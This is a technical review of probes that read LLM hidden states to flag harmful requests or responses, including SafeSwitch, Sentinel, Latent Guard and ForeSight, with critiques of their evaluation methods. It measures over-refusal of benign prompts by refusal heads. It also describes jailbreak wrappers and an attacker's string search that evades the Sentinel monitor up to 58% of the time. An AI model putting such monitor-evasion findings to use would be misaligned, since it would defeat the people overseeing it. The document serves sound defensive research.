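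An operator who can wait for the last prompt token can also probe the earlier ones without further delay, because the model processes all prompt positions in parallel. *Before the Last Token* located the original harmful request in 87 of the Llama jailbreaks that the final-token probe missed, and the same probe fired at that request in all 87. The paper then fitted two statistical models of how hidden states change along a prompt, one for harmful prompts and one for benign ones, and scored each new prompt by which of the two fitted it better. This method flagged 98.1% of the Llama jailbreaks and 9.5% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 72.2% and 23.0% for the final-token probe. The paper presents it as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. All the jailbreaks come from one set of templates, so the margin could shrink on other attacks.

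### Waiting for three tokens

SafeSwitch can also let the model write a few tokens before running the probes. This helps the compliance probe, because a response that starts with "I can't" is very likely a refusal. The probe for harmful requests gets worse, which Han and colleagues attribute to noise, since whether a request is harmful depends only on the request. They therefore run the harmful-request probe at h(0) and the compliance probe at h(3), which gives an F1 above 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and above 87% for the three other models they tested.

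Waiting for more than three tokens improves the score only slightly. A curve fitted to the scores for Llama levels off at about 90.7%, which represents a probe that waits for the whole response, and a probe that waits for three tokens scores close to that.

Han and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, so the prompt and the weights determine the whole response, including the three tokens. Generating those tokens adds computation that makes the outcome easier for a small probe to recognise, but it adds no new information. With random sampling, the tokens would add information too. In both cases, the probe's prediction comes three passes later, after the model has started to answer.

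The main SafeSwitch results all use the three-token setting:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → with SafeSwitch | XSTest score, before → with SafeSwitch | XSTest score, refusal head always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 6.6% | 73.5 → 62.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% → 11.1% | 70.5 → 61.5 | 40.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% → 9.0% | 74.0 → 54.0 | 30.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% → 7.6% | 79.0 → 55.5 | 2.0 |

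(The harmful requests are from SORRY-Bench. A higher XSTest score means fewer refusals of benign requests.)

An always-on refusal head blocks nearly every harmful request, but it also refuses many more benign ones. The last column shows that SafeSwitch's probes avoid much of this over-refusal, though SafeSwitch still loses 9 to 23.5 points.

Citing these numbers for a detector that acts before the model has written anything would be wrong. The paper attributes them to "pre-decoding predictions", but only one of the two probes makes its prediction before decoding. In the earlier version, Han and colleagues compared complete systems with different probe positions, and those that waited for a few tokens did better on every benchmark than those that didn't. The h(0) and h(3) settings therefore need separate scores, because the refusal head can set the first token at h(0) but only the fourth token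 onward at h(3).

An operator who uses the later setting also has to decide what to do with the first three tokens. If the model has written "Here are some", the refusal head must either continue from there or start again. Starting again is cleaner, but it requires the interface to hold back the opening of every response, including harmless ones, until the response has been classified.

SORRY-Bench also supplied training data for the probes and the refusal head, so it is an easy test for them. When Han and colleagues trained the refusal head only on another benchmark, TrustLLM, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, which is half the original rate but well above 6.6%.

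### Combining layers before the first token

SafeSwitch's best pre-answer probes are near the top of the model. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), argue for using several depths at once. Their detector, Sentinel, needs no response tokens. It joins the last prompt token's hidden states from five to eight layers into one vector and passes it to a small classifier.

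The argument for reading several layers is that different attacks make probes fail at different depths. Liu and colleagues added phrases to harmful prompts, such as a claim that the content was fictional, and ran a separate probe on every layer. No single layer's probe was reliable against every attack. On Qwen3-4B, probes on early layers detected prompts that began with this claim, but probes on the final layers largely missed them. On some other models, phrases at the end of the prompt mainly disrupted detection in the middle layers.

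They choose the layers as follows:

1. Train a probe on each layer and keep the layers whose AUROC on held-out prompts exceeds a threshold.
2. For each remaining layer, record how strongly its probe responds to each type of attack in a validation set. This list of scores is the layer's profile.
3. Start with the layer that has the highest AUROC. Go down the ranking and add a layer only if its profile is sufficiently different from those already chosen.
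4. Train the final classifier on the chosen layers together.

Step 3 is there because neighbouring layers tend to respond in the same way, so the five layers with the highest AUROC might all miss the same unsafe responses.

A classifier that reads several layers can't give a verdict until the deepest of them has finished. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel uses layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of 32, so in principle it could still trigger steering from layer 21 upwards. For Qwen3-8B, the deepest layer it uses is 32 of 36, which leaves four layers to steer. Liu and colleagues report a latency of about 50 milliseconds per prompt, and they use the verdict to reject a prompt before the model replies. To steer a later layer instead, the software might have to pause the forward pass while the classifier runs. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, and *ForeSight* also combine features from several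 layers, so they have to wait for the deepest one too.

Sentinel is harder to fool than a single-layer probe. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the detector's weights and searches for a string of characters that gets a harmful prompt past it. The attack always succeeded against a single layer, taking 13 steps on average. Its success rate against the full Sentinel rose from 17% to at most 58% over as many as 500 steps. Liu and colleagues call such attacks effectively infeasible, which seems too strong when they can succeed more than half the time.

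Sentinel averages about 94% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B across four test sets, but it was trained on 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions and 1,000 descriptions of cosy home scenes. Three of the test sets also consist of prompts for image generators. The labels describe the prompt, and there is no language-model response to predict. The fourth set, Labelled, is more varied, and Sentinel's accuracy there is about 84% on every model, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.78. The precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 84% of the items in that set are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would be just as accurate.

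Liu and colleagues find a strong signal as early as layer 1, while Han and colleagues do best near the top, probably because recognising an explicit description is easier than predicting whether a model will comply. An operator who wants to know how early a probe can run should look at results for the label they care about.

### The luckiest of 32 equal layers

Training a probe on every layer and reporting only the best one can overstate its accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and the probe on each would be right on 80% of prompts in the long run, so no layer is best. If all 32 probes are tested on the same 100 prompts, their scores will probably differ by chance, and the highest will tend to be above 80%.

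Suppose probes on 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on the same 100 prompts. Each probe's measured accuracy will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If the probes make their errors independently, the highest of the 32 scores will be about 88% on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one layer reaches 85%. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring layer and reports its score on those 100 prompts will then overstate its accuracy by about 8 points on average.

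In a real model, neighbouring layers hold similar information, so their errors are correlated. If the 32 layers behaved like five independent groups, the highest-scoring layer would average nearly 85%, almost 5 points above its true accuracy. A larger test set reduces this overestimate more than the correlation does. With 32 independent layers, the highest score would average about 84% on 400 prompts and just under 82% on 2,200, roughly the size of the SafeSwitch evaluation set.

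*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, a paper on detecting unsafe prompts, found that classifiers on different late layers performed comparably. When layers are this similar, the choice of layer barely affects how well the detector will work, but it can greatly change the reported score.

Researchers can avoid this upward bias by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. In the example, the researcher could compare the 32 layers on 100 validation prompts, then test only the best one on 100 new prompts. That layer will again score about 88% on the validation prompts, but its expected score on the new prompts is 80%, because the chance results that raised its first score won't systematically recur. A single test score could still easily be 75% or 85%.

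Han and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem than their 80/20 split might suggest. They describe no separate validation set, and they decided to wait for three tokens only after seeing how the scores changed. But their evaluation set is large, and their figure of "above 85% for the last few layers" covers a group of neighbouring layers rather than the single best one. Liu and colleagues choose layers on held-out prompts and validation attacks, then test on different datasets. Sentinel's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.3% when they used a less suitable group of layers.

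Researchers should use the same validation split for every other choice they make by comparing scores, including how many tokens to wait for. Before comparing layers, they should exclude any that come too late for the planned intervention. If they plan to steer at layer 15, they should compare only layers 1 to 14.

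## Harmful requests, planned refusals and the labels that confuse them

Choosing a layer on validation prompts keeps luck out of a probe's score, but the score still only measures how well the probe matches its labels. Papers on unsafe responses use labels for three different things:

- The request is harmful. This is a property of the prompt alone, and the label usually comes with the dataset.
- The model will refuse. This depends on the prompt and the model, and the label comes from the wording of the reply.
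- The response will be unsafe. This also depends on the prompt and the model, and the label comes from a judge who assesses what the reply contains.

An operator who wants to stop unsafe responses needs to detect them, but many detectors learn from labels for harmful requests instead. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much the labels for requests and responses differ. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and used a language model to judge the 41,944 replies. (Ram Vikas Mishra, the lead author, is not the Abhishek Mishra who led the study of latent harm monitors.) The approximate counts below are calculated from the paper's totals.

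| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled malicious | 20,700 | 1,500 |
| Prompt labelled benign | 19,700 | 50 |

A detector that recognised malicious prompts perfectly would raise an alarm before about 97% of the unsafe responses, but about 93% of its alarms would come before a safe response. Its AUROC for unsafe responses would be roughly 0.73, even though it uses no information about how any particular model will respond.

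These proportions won't carry over to every service. About 84% of the malicious prompts are prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, rather than direct requests for something dangerous. The judge checked only whether a reply complied with a malicious intent, so dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question would count as safe, and the bottom-right cell is almost empty as a result. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) sorts 1,250 responses into the same four cells and calls a harmful response to a safe prompt "drift".

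The seven models also differ in which prompts they answer unsafely. Of the prompts, 509 got an unsafe reply from at least one model, but only 18 got one from all seven, so a score based on the prompt alone can't predict every model's response correctly.

### Scores that rank failed attacks highest

A detector trained on harmful requests can even rank safe responses as more dangerous than unsafe ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a score to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They then put 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful replies from 5% to 27%.

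The score still separated wrapped harmful requests from wrapped harmless ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803. But its AUROC for predicting which of the 100 attacks would succeed was 0.220, well below chance, so the score tended to be higher for failed attacks than for successful ones. A filter built on this score, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed without it and only 4 of the 27 that worked.

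A likely reason is that the detector and the model respond to the same cues. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping each request's aim the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. The indirect versions were also the hardest to detect. When set to flag 1% of benign prompts, a detector called Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 24% of those it answered.

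### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Latent Guard was supposed to do better than this on requests that the model answers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and compared hidden states at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction, where the model has processed the whole request, and the last template token, where the states are h(0, l). A detector can use the states at either position without leakage.

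Zhao and colleagues studied requests where harmfulness and refusal did not match, such as harmful requests that a model answered. At the last instruction token, the model's internal states for these requests were mostly closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for answered harmless ones. At the last template token, the pattern reversed. They concluded that models mainly encode harmfulness at the instruction token and refusal at the template token.

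Latent Guard therefore reads the instruction token. It takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless training prompts and computes the mean hidden state of each group at every layer, μ⁺(l) and μ⁻(l). The score of a new prompt is

score = average over layers l of [cos(h(l), μ⁺(l)) − cos(h(l), μ⁻(l))]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the score is positive.

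Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard and similar detectors on 15 open models. They compared 38 "readers", each a combination of a scoring method, a read position and a training set. They describe the score that a reader gives to request x on model m as a mixture:

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + noise

J is a judgment of how harmful the request is, and P is the model's plan, meaning its propensity to refuse. If the plan dominates, the score can't serve as an independent check on the model, because an argument that persuades the model to comply will also lower the score. We can't work out a and b from detection results alone, because well-trained models refuse most plainly harmful requests. On ordinary data, a score based only on J and a score based only on P would both look like good detectors.

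### Using requests on which models disagree

To separate judgment from plan, Mishra and colleagues take two models, A and B, and keep only the requests that exactly one of them refuses. Let π(A) be the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals on these requests, and π(B) the AUROC of B's score for predicting B's refusals. Their statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

Now suppose both models get their scores from the same function s, as they would with a text classifier that ignores the model. Let x be a random request that only A refuses, and y a random request that only B refuses. Ignoring ties, which count half on each side,

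π(A) = P(s(x) > s(y))

π(B) = P(s(y) > s(x)) = 1 − π(A)

The second line holds because A answers every request in this set that B refuses. The two AUROCs therefore add up to 1, and Π is 0. This is true however good the classifier is, and even if A refuses far more often than B. The two scores don't have to be identical, as long as they rank the requests in the same order.

In an invented example, the shared classifier gives 0.8 and 0.4 to the two requests that only A refuses, and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two that only B refuses. A's refusals have the higher score in three of the four pairs, so π(A) is 0.75. B's refusals have the higher score in one pair, so π(B) is 0.25, and Π is 0. If each model instead had its own score that always ranked that model's refusals above the other's, both AUROCs and Π would be 1.

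For comparison, Mishra and colleagues also compute Π for a direct measure of the plan to refuse, which is the probability that the model's first token opens a refusal. Π for this measure is 0.45 on 1,048 ordinary prompts and 0.49 on a set of reworded prompts. For Latent Guard, the corresponding values are 0.04 and 0.05 at the instruction token, but 0.23 and 0.42 at the template token. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different signals.

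A low Π doesn't prove that a reader has found a judgment of harm. If all models shared part of their plan, a reader that detected only that part would also have a Π of 0.

### Where the 44% comes from

A model's refusals also detect harmful requests, so we can ask whether a reader of its internal states detects them better. Mishra and colleagues compared the two on 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones use slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. The other 536 are harmless but have jailbreak wrappers or alarming words, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination."

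The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set a reader's threshold so that the reader flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts the reader flagged. Without this step, a reader could catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall.

The table gives medians over the 15 models, with the number of training examples per class in brackets. TF-IDF is a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs, giving less weight to those that appear in most prompts. The sentence-embedding classifier uses a general-purpose vector for the text. Llama Guard 3 is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

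| Detector | What it reads | AUROC for harm | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | the reply | n/a | 32.1% | n/a |
| Latent Guard (100) | last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% | 0.05 |
| Latent Guard (100) | last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe (2,000) | last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% | 0.09 |
| TF-IDF (2,000) | prompt text | 0.75 | 23.9% | 0 |
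| Sentence embedding (2,000) | prompt text | 0.79 | 32.7% | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | prompt text | 0.81 | 39.5% | 0 |

These thresholds depend on the harm labels of the test prompts. That is fair for comparing detectors, but an operator has to fix a threshold in advance and might not get the same catch rates. The results also depend heavily on which prompts are used for calibration. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, a linear probe caught more than 70% of the persuasive and jailbreak prompts that models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts.

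At the instruction token, TF-IDF ranks prompts better than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models. TF-IDF had 20 times as many training examples, but this explains little of the gap, since Latent Guard reaches only 0.65 when trained on the same 2,000 examples per class. But at the matched false-alarm rate, the two detect about the same share of harmful prompts, so TF-IDF's advantage is mostly at higher false-alarm rates.

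Llama Guard 3 also does better than the original Latent Guard in every model. Zhao and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2-7B, for example, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%. Thresholds probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues used each detector's standard threshold, and every prompt in that test was harmful, so a detector that flagged more prompts would score higher. In the later study, persuasive framing barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts, but it pushed most of the prompts' scores below the standard threshold.

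The template-token result, 44% against 32%, is the strongest evidence for reading hidden states. The medians differ by about 12 points, but the median gain within a model, which need not equal that difference, is only 7.4 points. The gain is clear in 12 of the 15 models, and no model shows a clear loss.

Mishra and colleagues argue, with good evidence, that this reader's gain comes from the model's plan to refuse. Readers built to detect refusal catch just as much, between 40% and 45%. When a linear probe at the template token is trained on more harm labels, its gain over the refusal falls from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, and its Π falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Across the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 all beat the refusal by 4 to 10 points, while the rest have a Π of at most 0.18 and gain at most 3 points.

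The one exception is when the only harmless prompts are those with alarming words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples per class then beat the refusal by about 50 points, even at the instruction token. But at the same threshold, the linear probe at the instruction token also flags 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak wrappers.

### Refusals that string matching misses

A detector of planned refusals can catch more than the refusals themselves, partly because its score is continuous and can register cases where the model nearly refused. The other reason is how the researchers decide what counts as a refusal.

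Mishra and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from their fixed list, and count every other reply as an answer. When Qwen3-8B was asked for statistics to support an insulting stereotype, it replied that there was no credible evidence for the stereotype. They counted this reply as an answer because it contained none of the listed phrases.

Let π be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses according to the rule. Let h(ref) be the share of those that the reader flags, and h(ans) the share it flags among the prompts recorded as answered. The reader's gain is

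gain = (1 − π) × h(ans) − π × (1 − h(ref))

A reader can therefore only gain on harmful prompts recorded as answered. For the template-token Latent Guard, the medians are π = 0.32, h(ref) = 0.94 and h(ans) = 0.18. It loses about 2 points by missing some refusals and gains about 12 on recorded answers. (Medians of separate quantities don't combine exactly, which is why this differs from 7.4.)

Most of these "answers" may not be compliance. Mishra and colleagues had another language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that the rule had recorded as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in wording the rule missed. If the reader flags one of these refusals, the flag counts as correct even though the model refused.

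The researchers do not yet know how much of the gain comes from missed refusals, because they drew the 135 replies from all recorded answers, not just those to prompts the reader had flagged. They also read the openings of 12 replies to flagged prompts. Two were refusals worded differently, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied outright. Labelling the full replies properly would raise the model's own refusal rate and probably shrink the reader's advantage.

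String matching also mislabels compliant answers as refusals when they start with "As an AI", as OLMoE-1B-7B's often do. Mishra and colleagues therefore exclude this model, and another with unreliable labels, from their median Π.

The rule also affected part of the earlier evidence for separate harm and refusal signals. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the template tokens after the instruction reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%. Mishra and colleagues repeated this and found that the model mostly became incoherent. The number of harmful requests recorded as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that were real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 answers to 23.

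Karne samples eight replies to each prompt and uses a judge instead of string matching to label each one as complied, refused or deflected. A prompt counts as answered if at least one reply complies. The deflected label helps with polite evasions, and the repeated sampling catches models that comply only occasionally. But predicting whether a model will comply at least once in eight tries is different from predicting whether a particular response will be unsafe, so a detector's results on one task don't necessarily apply to the other.

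### How a judge's verdict gets into a detector

Labels made after the response contaminate a detector if it receives them, or something derived from them, as an input.

Suppose a guard model reads each complete response and records a hazard category, such as "weapons", in a log column that it leaves blank if the response is safe. A detector that uses this column will have a perfect AUROC, because any entry means that the response was unsafe. In deployment, the column is empty when the detector has to decide. The same guard can legitimately supply a category if it reads only the prompt, so one has to check what text the guard read to know whether the column leaks. The column's name isn't enough to tell.

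*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines OmniCompliance, a regulatory compliance benchmark whose cases include a rule, a scenario and an outcome. The outcome field describes the result in words, such as a fine of 725,000 euros for privacy violations, and is part of the text that detectors classify.

Removing the outcome field lowered the mean AUROC of a detector based on hidden states only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the wording of the scenarios also revealed the verdict. Without that field, a classifier that counts words and never uses the rule still had an AUROC of 0.896. So deleting the obvious leak may not be enough, particularly when people wrote the description after they knew the result. These are legal cases rather than model responses, but summaries written after an AI incident could easily have the same problem.

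A judge can also contaminate the labels by marking a response unsafe because the *request* was harmful. This inflates a detector's score even without leaked input. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It gives unsafe answers to 20 of the harmful ones, refuses the other 80 and answers all the harmless ones safely. A detector that outputs 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one has an AUROC of 0.78 for unsafe responses. The AUROC rises to 0.86 if the judge wrongly marks half of the refusals as unsafe because of their topic, and to 1 if it marks all of them as unsafe.

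These numbers are invented to illustrate a risk, not a documented failure. The detector uses only the prompt, so an audit of its inputs would find nothing wrong. The audit also has to cover the judge. For example, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues checked their judge on 1,050 replies. It agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with another 93% of the time. It agreed with the prompt labels only 63% of the time, so it cannot simply have been copying them.

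The verdict can also leak when researchers use it to choose examples, such as by dropping test responses on which judges disagree. The original Latent Guard chooses its training examples by behaviour, using harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. A reader trained on these examples at the template token can therefore learn to detect refusal, even though its classes are called "harmful" and "harmless". This isn't leakage, because the labels come from past replies. Choosing examples without regard to behaviour wouldn't fix the problem, because models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests anyway. Mishra and colleagues found almost the same gain when they trained on examples chosen that way.

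### Comparing probes with the words of the prompt

Researchers can test whether hidden states add anything to the prompt text by comparing a probe with a text classifier trained on the same prompts, labels and train-test split. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses logistic regression for both, so they differ only in whether they receive hidden states or word counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a guess of the most common label. That paper reports the probe's peak score minus the strongest baseline, a margin that can be inflated by chance because the peak comes from the highest-scoring layer.

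Latent Guard fails this test at the instruction token, where its AUROC is 0.65 against 0.75 for TF-IDF trained on the same 4,000 prompts. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its information would score 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the remaining words consistently led the probes to the wrong answer. The edited prompts may therefore be a harsher test than real ones.

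Probes beat text classifiers on some tasks. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the final prompt token to predict what kind of tool a query needs. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were about 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier trained on the same 1,600 queries. Mishra and colleagues found a smaller advantage on harmful requests. With 2,000 examples per class, a linear probe at the instruction token beat a sentence-embedding classifier by 0.11 AUROC on persuasively framed prompts, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models.

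In the most relevant comparison, Luo, Deng and colleagues used labels for unsafe responses to retrain their detector to predict whether an attack would succeed. They kept all versions of a request on the same side of each split. The retrained detector used the same kind of attention features as the earlier score, which was trained on harmful requests and had ranked successful attacks below failed ones. On the wrapped harmful prompts, the retrained detector's AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the earlier score.

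On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of attacks, the retrained detector had an AUROC of 0.725, against 0.651 for TF-IDF under the same procedure. The detector needs an extra pass over the prompt because it inserts a few artificial tokens that the model doesn't receive when it generates the reply. But it finishes before the reply begins, and it predicts the model's behavior better than the words of the prompt can, although the margin could be as small as 0.016.

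## Forecasting harm from the first generated token

ForeSight, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the hidden states at the first generated token, h(1, l) in the notation used here, to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. It uses no later tokens, and an operator can still stop the response before its second token. The doubts about ForeSight concern how Wang and colleagues chose and scored the test responses.

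### From thousands of numbers to one

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first token's hidden states contain signs of harm, but scattered among thousands of irrelevant numbers. Their method shrinks the states before classifying them:

1. For each layer, train a linear classifier on h(1, l), with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. Entry j of the hidden state has one weight for "harmful" and one for "safe", and the gap between them, a(j) = |w_harmful(j) − w_safe(j)|, measures how much the entry matters. Keep the entries with the largest gaps until they make up 35% of the total.
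2. Group the remaining entries that rise and fall together across the training examples, using a standard clustering method called k-means. Replace each group with its average.
3. Compute the F1 score of each layer's classifier on validation data. Rescale these scores so that the worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best gets 1, multiply each layer's averages by its weight, and join the results into one vector.
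4. Pass the vector to a small neural network, which outputs a probability. Predict "harmful" if it is at least 0.5.

If four entries have gaps of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the total is 10. The first entry alone exceeds the required 3.5, so the other three are discarded. If three layers have validation F1 scores of 60, 70 and 80, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1.

On Mistral-7B, the method starts with 131,072 numbers, selection leaves 49,799, and clustering leaves 640, or 20 per layer. (A 35% cutoff can't leave 38% of the entries when it takes the largest first, so that run probably used a higher one.)

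### Removing the responses on which judges disagree

ForeSight's three judges are Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3.5-27B. Each receives the finished reply without the request. This sensibly guards against mistaking a harmful request for a harmful response, but a judge may be unable to interpret a short answer such as "Yes, about two grams."

An invented example shows how keeping only the responses on which all three judges agree makes the test easier. The detector's alarm threshold is 0.5, and the last column treats the majority vote as the correct label.

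| Response | Votes for "harmful" | Detector's score | Is the detector right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | yes |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | no, it misses a harmful response |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | no, it raises a false alarm |
| E, F, G, H | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | yes |

If the researcher removes C and D, the detector is right on all six remaining responses. On the full set, it is right on six of eight and misses one of the three harmful ones. The detector never receives a vote, and its score for each remaining response is the same in both tests, but a live service would have to classify C and D too.

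In the real data, the rule discards harmful responses more often than safe ones. If two votes are enough to count a response as harmful, the rule discards half of Qwen3-8B's harmful responses (229 of 456) but 8% of its safe ones. On HarmEval, a benchmark of harmful requests, it discards 37 of 46 harmful responses.

Texts that people label differently are usually harder to classify. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three people classify political texts. On the tasks where people agreed most, the models' average agreement with one person was about 0.89 when the other two people agreed, and 0.66 when they didn't. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that classifiers of offensive language also did much worse on test items that divided the annotators, and warned that a system can score well because a test set lacks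 such items.

When Wang and colleagues examined the disputed responses, ForeSight's score tended to rise with the number of harmful votes, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34. An operator would need to know how many of the disputed responses ForeSight gets right, which a correlation doesn't measure.

Unanimous labels can still be wrong because language models make similar mistakes, so three matching verdicts are weaker evidence than they would be if the models erred independently. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

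### One hidden state against ten tokens of text

Wang and colleagues compare ForeSight with six classifiers that receive the first ten tokens of the reply as text. They use the three judges and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, without retraining them. The sixth classifier is RoBERTa, an older language model that they train on the same labels as ForeSight.

The table gives F1 scores, which in this study are the average of one score for finding harmful responses and one for finding safe ones. For the last column, Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on the benchmark in that row and tested it on the other four.

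| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: ForeSight / best text classifier | Qwen3-8B: ForeSight / best text classifier | ForeSight on the other four: Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 / 70.0 | 83.1 / 56.6 | 59.3 / 61.7 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 / 58.2 | 72.0 / 62.9 | 58.6 / 72.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 / 55.9 | 74.5 / 49.4 | 49.4 / 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 / 74.1 | 81.5 / 55.2 | 52.7 / 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 / 69.1 | 72.5 / 69.1 | 41.9 / 59.6 |

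ForeSight beats the best text classifier in all ten settings, though only narrowly on WildJailbreak. Its average F1 falls from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen when the requests are unfamiliar. Random guessing would score about 50 if half the responses were harmful. The lower scores are probably a better guide to how ForeSight would perform in use, where requests rarely come from the same source as the training data.

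The hidden state at the first token draws on the entire request, so it may carry more information than the first ten tokens of the reply. It is unclear whether the text classifiers also received the request. Wang and colleagues write that the judges and guard models did, but the prompt template in their appendix includes only the start of the reply. The template also instructs the classifier to prefer "safe" if the text is too short or ambiguous, and ten tokens such as "Here are some steps you can take to" are ambiguous without the request.

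RoBERTa, the only text classifier that Wang and colleagues trained for this task, receives only the reply and seems to have learned very little. In six of the ten settings, its accuracy and F1 exactly match those of a classifier that never predicts harm. In another experiment, its F1 was 49.84 whether it was trained on a quarter of the data or all of it.

Wang and colleagues didn't train a text classifier on the request and the first token together, so their results can't show whether the hidden states improve predictions over using that text alone.

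### Judges that are also baselines

The three judges that supply the labels are also compared with ForeSight. A judge given the whole response again should score close to 100%, because the test set contains only responses on which its verdict matched the label. When it receives only ten tokens, it is in effect predicting its own verdict on the whole response.

The judges' double role probably helps them. *Judging the Judges* (2025) describes a similar problem in search engine evaluation. Clarke and Dietz built a search system using the same approach that had produced a set of automatic relevance labels, and the system scored consistently higher on those labels than on human ones. ForeSight's lead over the judges is therefore unlikely to come from their double role.

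The judges' double role also affects other comparisons. ForeSight trains on their verdicts, so it can learn their definition of harm, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply their own definitions and score lower wherever these differ from the judges'. Wang and colleagues also plot how the text classifiers improve as they receive more of the reply. A judge's curve should approach 100% as the judge gets close to the full reply, so it can't show how many tokens an independent reader would need.

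*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to raise an alarm before a multi-turn attack succeeds. Three classifiers label each reply by majority vote, and none of them is used as a baseline. Because two votes are enough, replies to attackers stay in the test even when the classifiers disagree.

Yan and colleagues' benign conversations are probably cleaner than real ones. GPT-4o, one of the three classifiers that label the data, writes them, and the researchers regenerate any conversation in which even one classifier flags a turn. SafeDream's 7.9% false-alarm rate on the main benchmark therefore comes from conversations with no disputed turns. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that blind spots shared by all three classifiers could bias the labels, which would remain a problem even with entirely separate baselines.

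The voting rule can determine whether SafeDream's alarms count as early. On the main benchmark, the alarms come on average 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply if one vote is enough to label a reply harmful, 1.11 turns before it if two are needed, and 1.54 turns before it if all three are needed.

### One harmful response out of 94

ForeSight's highest F1 is 83.06, for Qwen3-8B on HarmEval, where its accuracy is 98.94%. RoBERTa has the same accuracy there but an F1 of only 49.73. Both pairs of scores are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, one of them harmful.

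One error in 94 gives an accuracy of 93/94, or 98.94%. For each class,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors)

where "correct" counts the members of that class that the classifier identifies, and "errors" counts all its mistakes. (With two classes, every mistake lowers both scores.)

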